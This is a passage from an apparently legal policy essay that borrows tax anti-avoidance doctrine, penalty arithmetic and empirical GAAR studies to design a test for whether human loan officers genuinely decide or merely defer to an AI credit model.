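A simple calculation suggests that these penalties deter less than one might expect. Suppose an arrangement saves a taxpayer $100,000 in tax. The authority has a 30% chance of challenging it, and the taxpayer has a 60% chance of losing if challenged. (Both probabilities are invented.) The overall chance of losing is then 18%. A taxpayer who loses pays the $100,000 plus a 40% penalty, or $140,000 in all. The expected cost is 18% of that, or $25,200, which leaves an expected gain of $74,800, about 75% of the tax saved.

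In general, if c is the chance of a challenge, l the chance of losing after a challenge, and p the penalty rate, the expected gain as a share of the benefit is:

1 − c × l × (1 + p)

The gain disappears when p = 1 / (c × l) − 1. With a 30% chance of challenge, the penalty must be about 456%. If disclosure raises the chance of challenge to 90%, a penalty of about 85% is enough.

| Penalty rate | Expected gain, 30% chance of challenge | Expected gain, 90% chance of challenge |
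|---|---|---|
| 20% (US, disclosed) | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 25% (Canada) | 77.5% | 32.5% |
| 40% (US, undisclosed) | 74.8% | 24.4% |
| 60% (UK) | 71.2% | 13.6% |

Tripling the penalty from 20% to 60% reduces the gain by about seven points if challenges are rare, while tripling the chance of a challenge reduces it by more than forty points at any of these rates. A legislature that wants to deter avoidance should therefore strengthen disclosure and audits before it raises the penalty.

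The table also shows that an avoider has little reason to disclose voluntarily. A taxpayer who discloses gets the 20% penalty rate but faces a 90% chance of challenge and keeps 35.2%, compared with a 30% chance of challenge and 74.8% kept by staying silent. The lower rate would make disclosure worthwhile only if the chance of challenge after disclosing were below 35%. This is a good argument for a separate penalty for failing to disclose, and for requiring promoters to report too.

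The model leaves out legal fees and the price of the arrangement, which both reduce the gain. It also leaves out reputation, although a bank may fear bad publicity more than a fine. It assumes that taxpayers care only about the average outcome, but a smaller penalty would deter a cautious taxpayer. It also assumes that disclosure doesn't affect the chance of losing. A full account of a scheme could help the authority win, but firms with strong cases may be the most willing to disclose. If taxpayers who disclosed lost only 40% of challenges, the penalty needed to remove the gain would rise from 85% to about 178%.

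Deterrence is harder for AI decisions than for tax avoidance because the lender can keep what it saved. A taxpayer who loses has to pay the tax, so the saving is gone before any penalty. A lender that saved $1 million in officers' wages keeps the money if the regulator merely orders it to do better. To deter this, the penalty would have to be about 556% of the saving at a 30% chance of challenge, or 185% at 90%. The regulator should therefore recover the saving first, which it could estimate roughly from the officer hours that real reviews would have taken.

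### Logs, declarations and samples

The AI counterpart to a tax return could be an annual filing backed by a decision log. For each case, the log would record which version of the model ran, when its output reached the loan officer, which documents she opened, when she decided and what she changed. The software should write the log as she works, because a lender that could assemble its records after a complaint would be like a taxpayer who discloses only once audited.

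In its filing, the lender would mainly declare a reliance rate, which is its own estimate of its deference rate. To estimate it, the lender would have to run a blind re-decision on some of its files. The regulator could then test its own sample. If Lender B declared 20% and the regulator found 90%, the lender would need a very good explanation. Knowingly declaring a false figure would also turn the case from avoidance into something closer to evasion, which is usually easier to explain to a judge.

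If the regulator sampled every large lender each year, the chance of a challenge would approach 100%, and a penalty of about 67% on top of the recovered saving would be enough. At 20 minutes a file, a sample of 1,000 files would take one officer about eight weeks. That workload is manageable for a big bank but heavy for a small lender, which the regulator might sample only once every few years.

The penalty should also depend on what the lender declares. A lender that honestly reports a high rate and describes its process could owe little or nothing the first time, somewhat as in Canada. Strict liability for undisclosed arrangements makes more sense once the panel has published enough opinions for lenders to know what it expects.

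### Vendors who sell compliance

Many lenders will buy their human review step from a software company. Suppose a vendor advertises a "compliant review" module that gives officers a queue of refusals, a large green button, and a setting that picks 5% of files at random to be overridden. The vendor resembles a tax shelter promoter because it designed the arrangement and profits from it. A lender couldn't use the vendor's assurances as an excuse under the reasoning in *Patel*.

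The vendor should pay a penalty as well. Britain penalizes people who enable tax avoidance that HMRC later defeats, and the penalty equals the fee they earned. Under the *Finance (No. 2) Act 2017*, HMRC needs an opinion from the GAAR panel before it can impose the penalty. Losing the whole fee from every sale would matter more to a vendor with fifty customers than a fixed fine would. But the penalty should apply only if the vendor knew, or should have known, that the module would produce empty reviews, because a vendor whose customer switched off half the features may have done nothing wrong.

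### What happens to the old decisions

When a court recharacterizes a transaction, it treats the transaction in law as what it was in substance. In *Gregory* this was enough to determine the tax, because the tax code already had rules for taxing dividends. An AI law has to set the consequences of recharacterizing a decision as the AI's. If the law allows AI decisions subject to safeguards, as in Britain, the lender owes the applicants the safeguards it withheld. The remedy is less clear if the law reserved the decision to a person.

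Suppose a regulator finds that the model made Lender B's decisions for two years, during which the lender refused 40,000 people. In the earlier sample, seeing the model's output seemed to change about 75 in every 1,000 decisions. If the same share held among the refusals, an officer deciding alone would have given about 3,000 of those people a different answer, but nobody knows which ones.

The regulator could declare all the refusals void, but that wouldn't approve the applications. Deciding all 40,000 again at 20 minutes each would take about 13,000 hours, or seven officers for a year. The lender could instead write to everyone it refused and review the cases of those who reply. This is much less work, but it misses people who have moved or who no longer expect anything from the lender. A sensible compromise might be to review every refused mortgage, and refused small loans only on request.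 For someone who has since lost the house she wanted to buy, only compensation would help.

The loans that the model approved should stand. Canceling them would punish borrowers who did nothing wrong.

Where a void decision leaves the earlier position in place, the remedy is simpler but more expensive. If the terminations in the benefits office were void, the office would owe each claimant all payments since the day they stopped, even those claimants an official would have cut off. A legislature might accept this because the office chose to skip the step, or it might let the office stop payments from the date of a new human decision.

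Requiring fresh decisions is a suitable remedy when a limit on AI decision-making protects each person's right to a human judgment. It does much less when the limit is meant to preserve human competence or keep power with people. For those purposes, the regulator would have to order changes to future decisions, such as requiring the lender to decide a share of cases without the model or requiring its board to write the criteria itself.

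## What the tax record shows

These rules on proof, disclosure and penalties are worth copying only if anti-avoidance law changes what firms do. Researchers have tested this mostly by comparing how much tax companies pay before and after their country adopts a GAAR. Court records are older and easier to find, but they provide less evidence than they seem to.

### Tax bills before and after a GAAR

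The broadest study, Cowx and Kerr's *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (*Contemporary Accounting Research*, 2024), found a significant fall in tax avoidance among companies whose country had enacted or strengthened a GAAR. Cowx and Kerr used a stacked difference-in-differences design. For each reform, they took the change in avoidance among companies in the reforming country and subtracted the change over the same years among companies in countries that did not reform at that time. They then pooled the results. The subtraction removes influences that affected both groups, such as a worldwide recession.

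Tax avoidance fell under both conventional general anti-avoidance rules (GAARs) and rules based on economic substance, whether the rules were new or strengthened. It fell among both domestic and multinational firms. It fell most among firms that had avoided the most tax beforehand, and among firms in countries where the taxpayer has the burden of proof.

A January 2020 draft of the study, which used a simpler regression than the published version, gives an idea of the size of the effect. The figures in this paragraph and the next two come only from that draft. It covered companies in 17 countries from 1998 to 2017, leaving out the United States because its many companies might have dominated the results. Cowx and Kerr measured avoidance by the effective tax rate, which is the tax expense in a company's accounts divided by its pre-tax profit. After a country adopted a GAAR, this rate rose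 by at least two percentage points, so a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 million would report at least $2 million more in tax.

The result survived most of their checks. They dropped Japan, which had the most companies in the sample, and then dropped companies that had changed their accounting methods. They also allowed for other anti-avoidance rules, which made the effect slightly smaller. When they allowed for those rules using only countries that had adopted their first GAAR, one of their three measures of avoidance no longer showed a significant effect.

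The size of the effect is open to doubt. In a separate test, the draft linked a GAAR to an increase in corporate tax revenue of 0.6 to 0.7% of GDP. Rich countries typically collect about 3% of GDP in corporate tax, so this would be roughly a fifth of the total, a large share for one rule that tax authorities seldom invoke. Governments often adopt a GAAR as part of a wider crackdown, and the estimate may include some of the effect of the other measures. The estimate is also probably less precise than it looks, because the draft calculated its margins of error as if the reform had reached each company separately, when there were only 17 countries.

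The finding about the worst avoiders has its own problem, because the draft identified them by their low tax rates in the three years before the reform. Companies with unusually low rates for three years tend to have higher ones later even without a reform. The finding about the burden of proof is more useful to a drafter and gives some support to making Lender B prove that its officers decide, although countries that put the burden on taxpayers may differ in other ways too.

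China's GAAR took effect on January 1, 2008. Leung, Richardson and Taylor (2019), in *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance*, followed 517 Chinese firms from 2006 to 2010, or 2,585 firm-years, and found that avoidance fell after the rule began. But China replaced its whole corporate tax law on the same day and cut the standard rate from 33% to 25%, which by itself makes avoidance less rewarding. The new law applied to every firm in the sample, so comparing those firms can't isolate the GAAR's effect. Leung and colleagues attribute the fall to the strict new legislation and the consolidation of Chinese tax law. China is also one of the 17 countries in Cowx and Kerr's draft, so the two studies are not fully independent.

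The Chinese study also found that before 2008, firms with a Big Four auditor or tax experts on the board avoided less tax than other firms, and that the difference shrank once the GAAR was in force. The law seems to have partly replaced the firms' own checks. The same could happen with AI. A lender with a good internal review team might cut the team once a regulator starts sampling files. The regulator would then replace some human judgment as well as add some.

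### Weaker results from nearby rules

The clearest null result comes from a British rule that since 2016 has required large businesses to publish their tax strategy, in the hope that public scrutiny would discourage avoidance. Xia (2024), in *Qualitative Disclosure as a Tax Enforcement Mechanism*, compared publicly traded firms and found mostly no significant effect. Reports containing figures may work better. *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance* examined a rule requiring multinationals with revenue above €750 million to report to tax authorities country by country. Their effective tax rates rose, but mainly among moderately aggressive firms. The most aggressive firms, which already had affiliates in tax havens, changed only a little.

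That is roughly the opposite of what Cowx and Kerr found about the worst avoiders. Both findings could be right, because a report only exposes a scheme, while a GAAR can cancel it. For AI, the findings suggest that a lender's published statement about "meaningful human oversight" would change little, and that even a filed deference rate might have the most effect on lenders that were only a bit careless.

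Anti-avoidance rules can also work while effective tax rates fall. The EU Tax Observatory's *The New Face of Corporate Tax Competition* (2025) reports that multinationals' effective tax rate in the European Union fell by 2.7 percentage points between 2014 and 2022, despite many anti-avoidance reforms. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) attributes 0.9 points of the fall to cuts in tax rates and 0.6 to changes in what governments tax. Member states had closed some avoidance routes while granting new deductions. Without the anti-avoidance reforms, the effective rate might have fallen further. A legislature could likewise adopt a strict test of whether a human decided, then exempt one use of AI after another.

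Firms may also respond to a GAAR by investing elsewhere. In a later working paper, *Anti-tax avoidance rules and the real effects on foreign direct investment*, Cowx and Kerr studied 12 cases in which a country adopted or changed a GAAR. Over the next two years, foreign direct investment into those countries grew 9.7 to 11.6 percentage points more slowly than in countries without such a change. The slowdown remained when they excluded money that was only passing through a country. They also discuss a 2023 study by Erokhin, which used an index of how strict each country's rules were and found no significant effect on investment. If the slowdown is real, some of the companies that stayed away may have had lawful plans.

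### Canada's score in court

The most complete count of court results comes from Canada, whose GAAR dates from 1988. Knowledge Bureau's *CRA Gives Guidance on GAAR Rulings* (2013) reports tax agency figures showing that auditors had referred 1,125 files to the agency's GAAR committee by June 2013. The committee recommended using the GAAR in 865 of them, as the main argument in 378 and as a fallback in 487. Only 52 files had led to court cases, of which the government had won 26 and lost 26.

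The government won a larger share of GAAR cases after 2005, when the Supreme Court of Canada explained how to apply the rule. It won 18 cases and lost 13 from then on, so it must have won 8 and lost 13 before. Lexpert, a magazine for lawyers, gives different totals but a similar trend, with 7 wins in 19 cases before 2005 and 14 in 26 afterwards. The agency credits its better understanding of the rule. It may also have become better at choosing cases.

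Sources differ on how often the Canadian government loses when it applies the GAAR. A 2014 report by Canada's auditor general, reproduced in International Tax Review's *The Canadian General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, gives 28 government wins in 54 cases. Osler's *A new era for the Canadian GAAR* (2023) puts the government's losses at about 24, fewer than the tax agency itself had counted in 2013, and compares them with more than 1,300 GAAR assessments. The government's loss rate is therefore less than 2% as a share of the law firm's count of assessments, but about half as a share of the agency's count of cases.

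People who know this record disagree about what it proves. Department of Finance Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* calls the GAAR "reasonably effective", and BLG's *Canada releases consultation paper to strengthen the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (2022) reports C$4.1 billion in GAAR assessments for the fiscal years 2016 to 2021. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) opposed the government's plan to strengthen the rule, complaining that it had not named one case it lost and should have won. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Loomer, a tax scholar, told a parliamentary committee that academic commentators generally think the GAAR has fallen short of its aims. He thought it was too early to say whether the 2024 amendments would change how judges decide cases.

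### Why a win rate says so little

Suppose a tax authority challenges 100 arrangements. In 60 of them the taxpayers have almost no chance and pay up. In 20 the authority has almost no chance and drops the matter. The other 20 are close, so they go to court, where each side wins 10. Now suppose a new penalty deters taxpayers from attempting 50 of the 60 hopeless arrangements, so those 50 don't appear in any record. The number of abusive arrangements, counting those conceded and those lost in court, falls from 70 to 20, but the authority still wins 10 cases out of 20. A government that wins half its cases may therefore have a rule that deters nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

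The tally of court wins also leaves out settlements. In 2005 the IRS announced that it had collected $3.2 billion in settlements with more than 1,100 people who had bought versions of one tax shelter, "Son of BOSS".

An argument can appear weak because it is used in weak cases. Goodmans' *Is Sham A Successful Argument For The Crown?* (2025) examined 27 Canadian cases in which the government argued that a transaction was a sham. The government won 7 of the 16 cases in which it made that argument without the GAAR, but only 2 of the 11 in which it used both. Adding the GAAR is unlikely to have weakened the sham argument. The numbers are small, but Goodmans suggests that the government may add arguments when it has no really persuasive one.

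The British panel's record is much more one-sided than Canada's. Its published opinions have gone overwhelmingly against taxpayers, beginning in 2017 with a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion. This is weak evidence of how well the British GAAR works, because HMRC chooses which arrangements to refer and has good reason to start with the outrageous ones.

A regulator of AI decisions should expect the same distortions. If it takes only the worst lenders to court, it will win nearly every time. If those lenders settle, it may win half of the cases that remain. Legislators who judged the regulator by its win rate would encourage it to avoid the difficult cases that would clarify the law.

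### Shelters that came back

In *Compaq Computer Corp. v. Commissioner* (2001), Compaq had bought shares in a Dutch company just before a dividend and sold them immediately afterwards. It lost $20.7 million on the shares and earned a $22.5 million dividend, from which the Netherlands withheld $3.4 million in tax. Compaq claimed a credit for the Dutch tax against its American tax. The Tax Court counted the Dutch tax as a cost, found that Compaq had expected to lose money, and denied the credit. An appeals court reversed the decision because Compaq had made about $1.9 million before tax.

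Advisers learned from that ruling that their next shelter needed to earn a small profit before tax. Congress responded in 2010, almost twenty years after Compaq's 1992 trade, by requiring a substantial pre-tax profit. But a profit of $1.9 million might still look substantial beside a credit of $3.4 million, so Congress also directed the Treasury to write rules that count foreign taxes as costs in appropriate cases.

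Other schemes have been tried again after losing in court. Mr. Knetsch lost in 1960, but in 1993 the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie did something very similar on a larger scale, with a different kind of policy. It insured the lives of about 36,000 employees, borrowed against the policies and deducted the interest. The plan would lose money every year before tax. In *Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2001), an appeals court relied on *Knetsch* to disallow the deductions, and the government eventually won the other main cases about such plans. Congress had already restricted the deduction in 1996.

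The small insurance companies in *Patel* belong to a more recent wave. The Tax Court ruled against the owners in *Avrahami v. Commissioner* in 2017 and in many cases since. The later cases don't prove that people kept buying these arrangements despite the defeats. The Patels' penalties, for example, concern the years 2013 to 2015, before the first of those rulings. A scheme can spread for years before a court considers it, and the Canadian auditor general described how the tax agency has to find and reassess imitators while it waits for a judgment.

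Some taxpayers may adapt without changing a scheme. Cowx and Kerr's draft raises the possibility that aggressive firms take extra doubtful positions so that they can give some up when they negotiate with the tax authority, in which case a GAAR could increase avoidance. A lender could similarly run a second review process that it expects the regulator to condemn, then offer to fix it if the regulator leaves the main one alone.

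A vendor could adapt to a test of human decision faster than a tax adviser adapts to a court judgment, because it can update every customer's software overnight. If a panel's opinion named a minimum review time, for example, the vendor could make that the default setting.

### Grading the evidence

The table grades the main conclusions as evidence about tax and then considers whether each would hold for AI decisions.

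| Conclusion about tax | Grade | For AI decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A new or stronger GAAR reduces avoidance | Suggestive | Plausible if firms must file data that the regulator can check, as taxpayers do |
| A GAAR works better when the taxpayer has the burden of proof | Suggestive | Likely to carry over, because the lender holds the evidence |
| A published statement of policy does little by itself | Suggestive, from one British study | Likely to carry over |
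| A win rate does not measure deterrence | Well supported | Carries over unchanged |
| Planners redesign schemes to fit a known test | Well supported that it happens, unknown how often | Carries over, and probably happens faster |
| A GAAR reduces foreign investment | Suggestive, with one study finding no effect for anti-avoidance rules in general | Unknown |
| The avoidance that firms gave up was mostly abusive | Unknown | Unknown, but a regulator could measure it |

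The last row matters most to a legislature that wants to stop empty reviews without discouraging lenders from using useful software. Tax researchers can see that a company paid more tax, but they usually can't see which transactions it gave up or whether a court would have allowed them. They can also study only the reforms that governments happened to pass.

An AI regulator could arrange a better comparison before the law takes effect. Suppose 200 lenders use credit models. The legislature could choose 100 by lot to face the test this year and apply it to the others next year, while the regulator runs blind re-decisions at all 200. If the average corrected deference rate fell from 80% to 50% in the first group and from 80% to 70% in the second, the test would account for about 20 points of the first group's 30-point fall. The regulator could also record which tools the first group stopped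 using. If those lenders had mostly dropped software that helped officers read the files, the test would be deterring the wrong thing. Applicants to the second group would wait a year longer for protection, but many laws already cause such delays by applying to the largest firms first.

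## What uncertainty and litigation would cost

If lenders drop software that helps officers read files, one likely reason is that they can't tell what the test requires. People also have to pay for lawyers and samples when a law is vague, and they may wait years for a court to explain it. A more precise law would reduce these problems, but planners would also know exactly what they have to get around.

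### Paying once for a rule or every time for a standard

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards partly as a question of when someone works out what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule does most of that work before anyone acts, which is expensive. If it writes a standard instead, each firm has to predict what a judge will say, and the judge has to decide afterwards. Because most of a rule's cost comes at the start, while a standard's cost recurs with every use, rules tend to be cheaper when the conduct is common and standards when it is rare.

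Suppose a rule costs W more to write than a standard, and a standard costs A more each time somebody applies it. The rule is cheaper once people have applied the law more than W / A times. To use invented amounts, suppose W is $5 million. If a company spends an extra $200,000 to find out how a standard treats a complicated deal, the rule breaks even after 25 deals, and there may never be 25 deals like Project Soy. If checking a loan refusal against a standard costs an extra $20, the rule breaks even after 250,000 refusals, which lenders in a large country could reach fairly quickly.

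Kaplow's reasoning supports standards for tax shelters, which are few and large, and rules for AI decisions, which are small and number in the millions. But a regulator could run far fewer tests by checking each lender's review system once a year instead of checking every refusal. For each lender, a sample of 1,000 blind re-decisions at half an hour each would take 500 hours and cost $30,000 at $60 an hour. Testing 200 lenders would cost $6 million a year, while checking five million refusals at $20 each would cost $100 million.

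Testing systems costs far less than testing decisions, but its annual cost of $6 million is still more than the one-time cost of the rule. On these figures, a rule would be the better choice, as long as it kept working after the legislature wrote it.

### Rare transactions that stop being rare

The tax scholar David Weisbach has given the best-known argument that an anti-avoidance standard can keep tax law simpler than rules alone. A simple rule will treat some odd transaction too generously, which does little harm while the transaction is rare. But once advisers notice the mistake, they sell the transaction to their clients, and it is no longer rare. A legislature that has only rules must predict every odd transaction or keep adding provisions, which make the law longer and give planners new wording to exploit. If it also has an anti-avoidance standard, it can write simple rules for common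 transactions and leave the strange ones to the courts.

A drafter who limited AI decisions with rules alone might begin by requiring an officer's signature on every refusal. After officers signed in bulk, she would add a minimum review time. When they left files open without reading them, she would require them to scroll to the end, and she would then need more rules to deal with misleading summaries, queues and lapsed applications. Lender A would have to obey all these rules, though it had caused none of the problems. If the law also had a test of substance, she might need only a rule that the officer open the original documents and record a decision.

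Weisbach's defense depends on most people never having to think about the standard. That is roughly true in tax, where nobody suspects an ordinary salary of lacking economic substance. But Lender A's officers are ordinary too, and from outside they look just like Lender B's. A test of AI authority would therefore worry many honest lenders unless the law gave them a cheap way to show they comply.

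### Doing too much or nothing at all

Economists have worked out how firms respond when they don't know where the line is. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, found that a vague standard can make them do either too much or too little. In terms of AI, let x be how heavily a lender relies on its model, L(x) the harm this causes others, and F(x) the chance that a court finds x too high. Let x* be the level of reliance that best balances benefit and harm. If a lender that loses must pay for all the harm, its incentive at x* depends on this expression, in which L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of losing rise with x:

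[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

The first part is positive because the lender may never have to pay for the extra harm, which tempts it to rely on the model too much. The second part has the opposite effect, because relying on the model slightly less improves the lender's chance of paying nothing. The lender does too little to comply if the whole expression is positive and too much if it is negative.

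Suppose a lender handles 100,000 files a year, and each minute of review per file costs it $100,000 a year. The legislature intended ten minutes but wrote "adequate time", and the courts are equally likely to require 8, 10 or 12 minutes. A lender that falls short pays a fixed penalty of $3 million if the regulator checks. The table gives the lender's expected cost, including the cost of review.

| Minutes per file | 35% chance of a check | 90% chance of a check |
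|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.05 million | $2.70 million |
| 8 | $1.50 million | $2.60 million |
| 10 | $1.35 million | $1.90 million |
| 12 | $1.20 million | $1.20 million |

With a 35% chance of a check, the cheapest choice is no review. With a 90% chance, it is a 12-minute review, two minutes longer than the legislature wanted. If the law had plainly required ten minutes, complying would have cost $1 million and been the cheapest choice in both columns. Uncertainty can also do more harm than adding two minutes, because a nervous lender can protect itself by giving up the model, even if the model helps its officers.

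Calfee and Craswell show that the design of the penalty can correct this. If firms pay only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed, a near miss costs them almost nothing, so they have no reason to overcomply. They will undercomply, however, unless the law also multiplies the penalty to make up for the chance of escaping it. A drafter could therefore start the penalty near zero for a lender that just misses the standard and raise it steeply for one like Lender B. Deterring deliberate avoidance requires large penalties, but it would be a mistake to apply them to near misses.

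The model is simple in that it assumes firms care only about average outcomes and that one number describes their conduct. Calfee and Craswell also suggest moving the stated standard up or down to offset the distortion, but they concede that very little is known about how rewording a standard affects what courts do.

Uncertainty can hurt a firm even if its conduct hardly changes. According to a 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, this happens when regulators are more likely to pursue larger departures from the law. A firm gains nothing if its conduct turns out to be well above the legal standard, but it loses if its conduct turns out to be below it. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov infer that large, well-advised companies will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. A legislature might therefore get big lenders to accept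 a stricter limit on AI decisions by telling them exactly how the regulator will test those decisions.

### The rule-of-law objection

Besides the expense, critics of anti-avoidance standards argue that people should be able to find out what the law requires before they act, and that a legislature should set those requirements rather than an official who dislikes the result. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026), which favors limited government and simple taxation, made this argument when it asked the Tenth Circuit to rehear *Liberty Global*, complaining of "regulation by litigation". In 2010, the Treasury and the IRS announced that they "do not intend to issue general administrative guidance" on which transactions the economic substance doctrine covers. So a taxpayer who follows the text of the law in good faith can still owe a penalty for misjudging whether the doctrine applies.

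The brief warns that even moving savings into a tax-favored Roth retirement account might fail both halves of the test, because the saver moves the money only for the tax benefit and is no richer afterwards. The example is weaker than it looks, because Congress created Roth accounts to provide that benefit, and the Tenth Circuit's standard covers only benefits that Congress didn't intend.

A better example in the brief is *Summa Holdings, Inc. v. Commissioner* (2017), where another appeals court let taxpayers get around the limit on Roth contributions by combining Roth accounts with a special kind of export company. The judges thought Congress might not have intended this, but held that it followed from the text. The *Liberty Global* majority distinguished the case by saying that Congress had deliberately given export companies a benefit without requiring economic substance. That doesn't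 quite answer the brief, since the government had argued in *Summa* that Congress never anticipated the combination. An AI law will also produce combinations that nobody foresaw, and judges will disagree about whether the legislature would have objected to them.

Judge Eid made a similar complaint when the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case. In her view, the majority's standard "gives too much deference to courts and the government" to provide the clarity taxpayers need. Law360's *Liberty Global v. United States* lists associations of manufacturers, fuel and petrochemical producers, and foreign traders, so interest in the case went well beyond telecommunications. In Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), the foundation's director of litigation, who later signed its rehearing brief, predicted more aggressive use of the doctrine.

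*Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), a post on a tax procedure blog, defends the majority and calls Project Soy's steps "farcical". A company that admits its steps fail the test, as Liberty Global did, has had plenty of warning. The objection is much stronger for Lender A, which is doing something ordinary and may not know how to prove it.

Some critics question who has the power to write such a test. Jellum (2015) argues in *Dodging the Taxman* that the US Treasury's general anti-abuse regulation is unconstitutional. An AI regulator that created a test of substance without clear authority would invite a similar challenge, so the legislature should enact the test itself.

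It could also tie the test more closely to the statute's wording. Choi writes in *The substantive canons of tax law* that courts have traditionally weighed the facts of the taxpayer's case and ignored the tax statute at issue, although some judges consider the statute anyway. He proposes treating anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions about what a statute means, which its text or purpose can rebut. An AI law could presume that "decide" requires a person's own judgment unless the legislature writes that a signature is enough. Lenders would still argue about what counts as judgment, but they would know which limits require it.

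### Seven years and eight months

Liberty Global carried out Project Soy in December 2018 and sued for its refund in 2020. The trial judge ruled against it in 2023, and the appeals court affirmed in April 2026. The full court refused to rehear the case on August 17, 2026, nearly seven years and eight months after the transaction. The Patels have waited even longer. The Tax Court did not rule on their 2013 penalties until November 2025, and they then appealed.

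These two cases were hard fought, and most disputes probably settle sooner. Reliable figures on the average length of a GAAR dispute, or on what firms spend to comply with a GAAR, are hard to find. Covington's description of how *Liberty Global* affects companies' legal opinions, disclosures, penalty risks and plans for defending an audit gives some idea of the work involved. Companies pay for much of that work even if they never go to court.

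A delay of this length matters more for AI than for tax, because a company can replace its AI model many times during litigation, while the facts of a tax year stay the same. Liberty Global finished Project Soy before OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. By the time the court refused a rehearing, a lender that replaced its credit model every year would have been on its eighth, and a supplier that retrained its model every three months would have produced about thirty versions.

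Lender B would also keep refusing people during the case. It refused 40,000 in two years, and at that pace it would refuse about 150,000 more before a case as slow as *Liberty Global* ended. A tax authority can collect its money with interest when a case ends, but a family that missed out on buying a house six years earlier can't buy it at the old price.

A late judgment can still be useful if it concerns something that lasts longer than the model. Suppose a court rules against Lender B because its officers have 48 seconds per file and lose their bonuses for disagreeing with the model. That ruling will also apply to the next eight models. If the court instead relies on how version 3 displayed its scores, the lender's lawyers will point out that version 11 displays them differently. The regulator should therefore build its case, where it can, on staffing, time, incentives and measurements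 of how often officers defer to the model. It should also make lenders keep working copies of old versions so that an expert can test them.

### Making the test more predictable

A legislature can answer some questions before they reach a court, but each way of doing so creates a new boundary for planners to plan around.

One way is a safe harbor, a rule that protects specified conduct from legal challenge. It could protect lenders whose officers record a decision and a reason before they see the model's output. This is close to what the limit is meant to achieve, so it wouldn't matter much if lenders did only what the safe harbor required. But officers could type "refuse" in every file and then change the answer wherever the model recommends approval, so the protection should end if their first answers hardly vary from file to file. A safe harbor for spending ten minutes on each file would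 be much worse, because an officer could leave the file open for that long without reading it.

The safe harbor should also cover the process as a whole, as the Tenth Circuit judged Project Soy as a whole. Lender B shouldn't be able to rely on a careful final review if its queues have already shut out the weaker applicants.

An advance ruling gives one firm an answer before it acts. The lender describes its review process, and the regulator says in writing whether it passes. This would suit a lender about to spend heavily on new software. However, a vendor might get its ruling with a demonstration in which officers take fifteen minutes a file, then sell the software to lenders who allow 48 seconds. The ruling should therefore list the facts it depends on and lapse when they change. If it also lapsed with every new version of the model, a lender whose supplier retrains every three months would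 need four rulings a year. A more practical rule would let the ruling remain valid after an update as long as the deference rate stays about the same.

Published examples are cheaper and help everyone at once. They work best in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, two officers might both agree with the model in 98% of cases, but one reads the documents first and the other reads only a summary. A planner will copy the details of the approved example and leave out whatever made it genuine, so the regulator has to explain why each approved example passes.

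A numerical presumption is the most precise of these tools. The law might presume that officers really decide if the deference rate in a sample is 30% or less, and let the regulator rebut this with other evidence. Chance would strongly affect the results of small samples. A lender with a true rate of 25% and only 20 disputed files would exceed 30% about one time in five. An honest lender just over 30% should be able to ask for a larger sample, and the regulator should presume a breach only when even the low end of the likely range is far above 30%. Lenders would aim for 30%, but they would struggle to reach it unless their officers disagreed with the model when they should.

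A drafter could combine a rule with a standard. A simple rule, such as a requirement to log what the officer opened and when, would apply to every file, while the test of substance would apply only to the system as a whole. Lenders would follow the rule millions of times at little cost, and the regulator would apply the standard a few hundred times a year.

### Who would pay

Small lenders would find the test hardest to afford because a good sample costs about the same whatever the lender's size. The $30,000 sample would cost 30 cents per decision for a lender with 100,000 decisions a year and $15 per decision for one with 2,000. The obvious way to save money is to use a smaller sample. The table keeps the proportions of disputed files found earlier at Lender A and Lender B, with 95% ranges in brackets.

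| Files re-decided | Hours | Lender A's deference rate | Lender B's deference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 25% (11–47%) | 90% (84–94%) |
| 200 | 100 | 25% (5–70%) | 90% (74–97%) |

A sample of 200 files is enough to show that Lender B has a problem, but not enough to show that Lender A doesn't, because only four of Lender A's files would be in dispute. So a cheap sample works fairly well for identifying careless lenders but badly for reassuring good ones. That is a problem for a small lender that needs the reassurance to use the model at all.

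Small lenders that use the same review software could share the work. If 50 lenders each spent ten hours having 20 files re-decided, the regulator would get a sample of 1,000 files and learn whether the shared screens and settings lead officers to defer. One lender that punished its officers for disagreeing would hardly change the average, so the regulator would still have to look separately at staffing and pay.

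Cautious lenders could also miss out on useful tools, a loss that is harder to measure. Suppose a tool that reads payslips would save a lender $50,000 a year. A legal opinion costs $40,000, and the lawyer sees a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty, which adds $50,000 in expected cost. The lender will probably reject the tool, even if its officers would have used the time saved to read the rest of the file. A less scrupulous lender might skip the opinion, ignore the risk and buy the tool anyway. A short list of exempt tools would help, because lenders could check it without paying a lawyer.

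Courts would have more work as well. If one in a hundred of the 40,000 people whom Lender B refused sued, judges would get 400 cases about the same screens and 48 seconds. They could hear the evidence about the review system once and let every applicant rely on the finding. Each applicant would then have to show only that she went through that system and what she lost because of the refusal.

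## A draft clause tried on hard cases

The legislature's wording of the test partly determines how many of these cases reach a judge. Two guides explain how to draft a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) and include sample clauses: Arnold's *Protecting the Tax Base of Developing Countries* (2019), written for the United Nations, and Waerzeggers and Hillier's *Introducing a General Anti-Avoidance Rule (GAAR)* (2016), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

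Arnold's typical GAAR has the same three conditions as Canada's: a tax benefit, a purpose of obtaining it, and an abuse of the tax law. The statute must also define an arrangement, set the consequences and provide a procedure. In its summary of the other guide, the IMF says a GAAR should stop "blatant, artificial or contrived arrangements" without hindering ordinary business.

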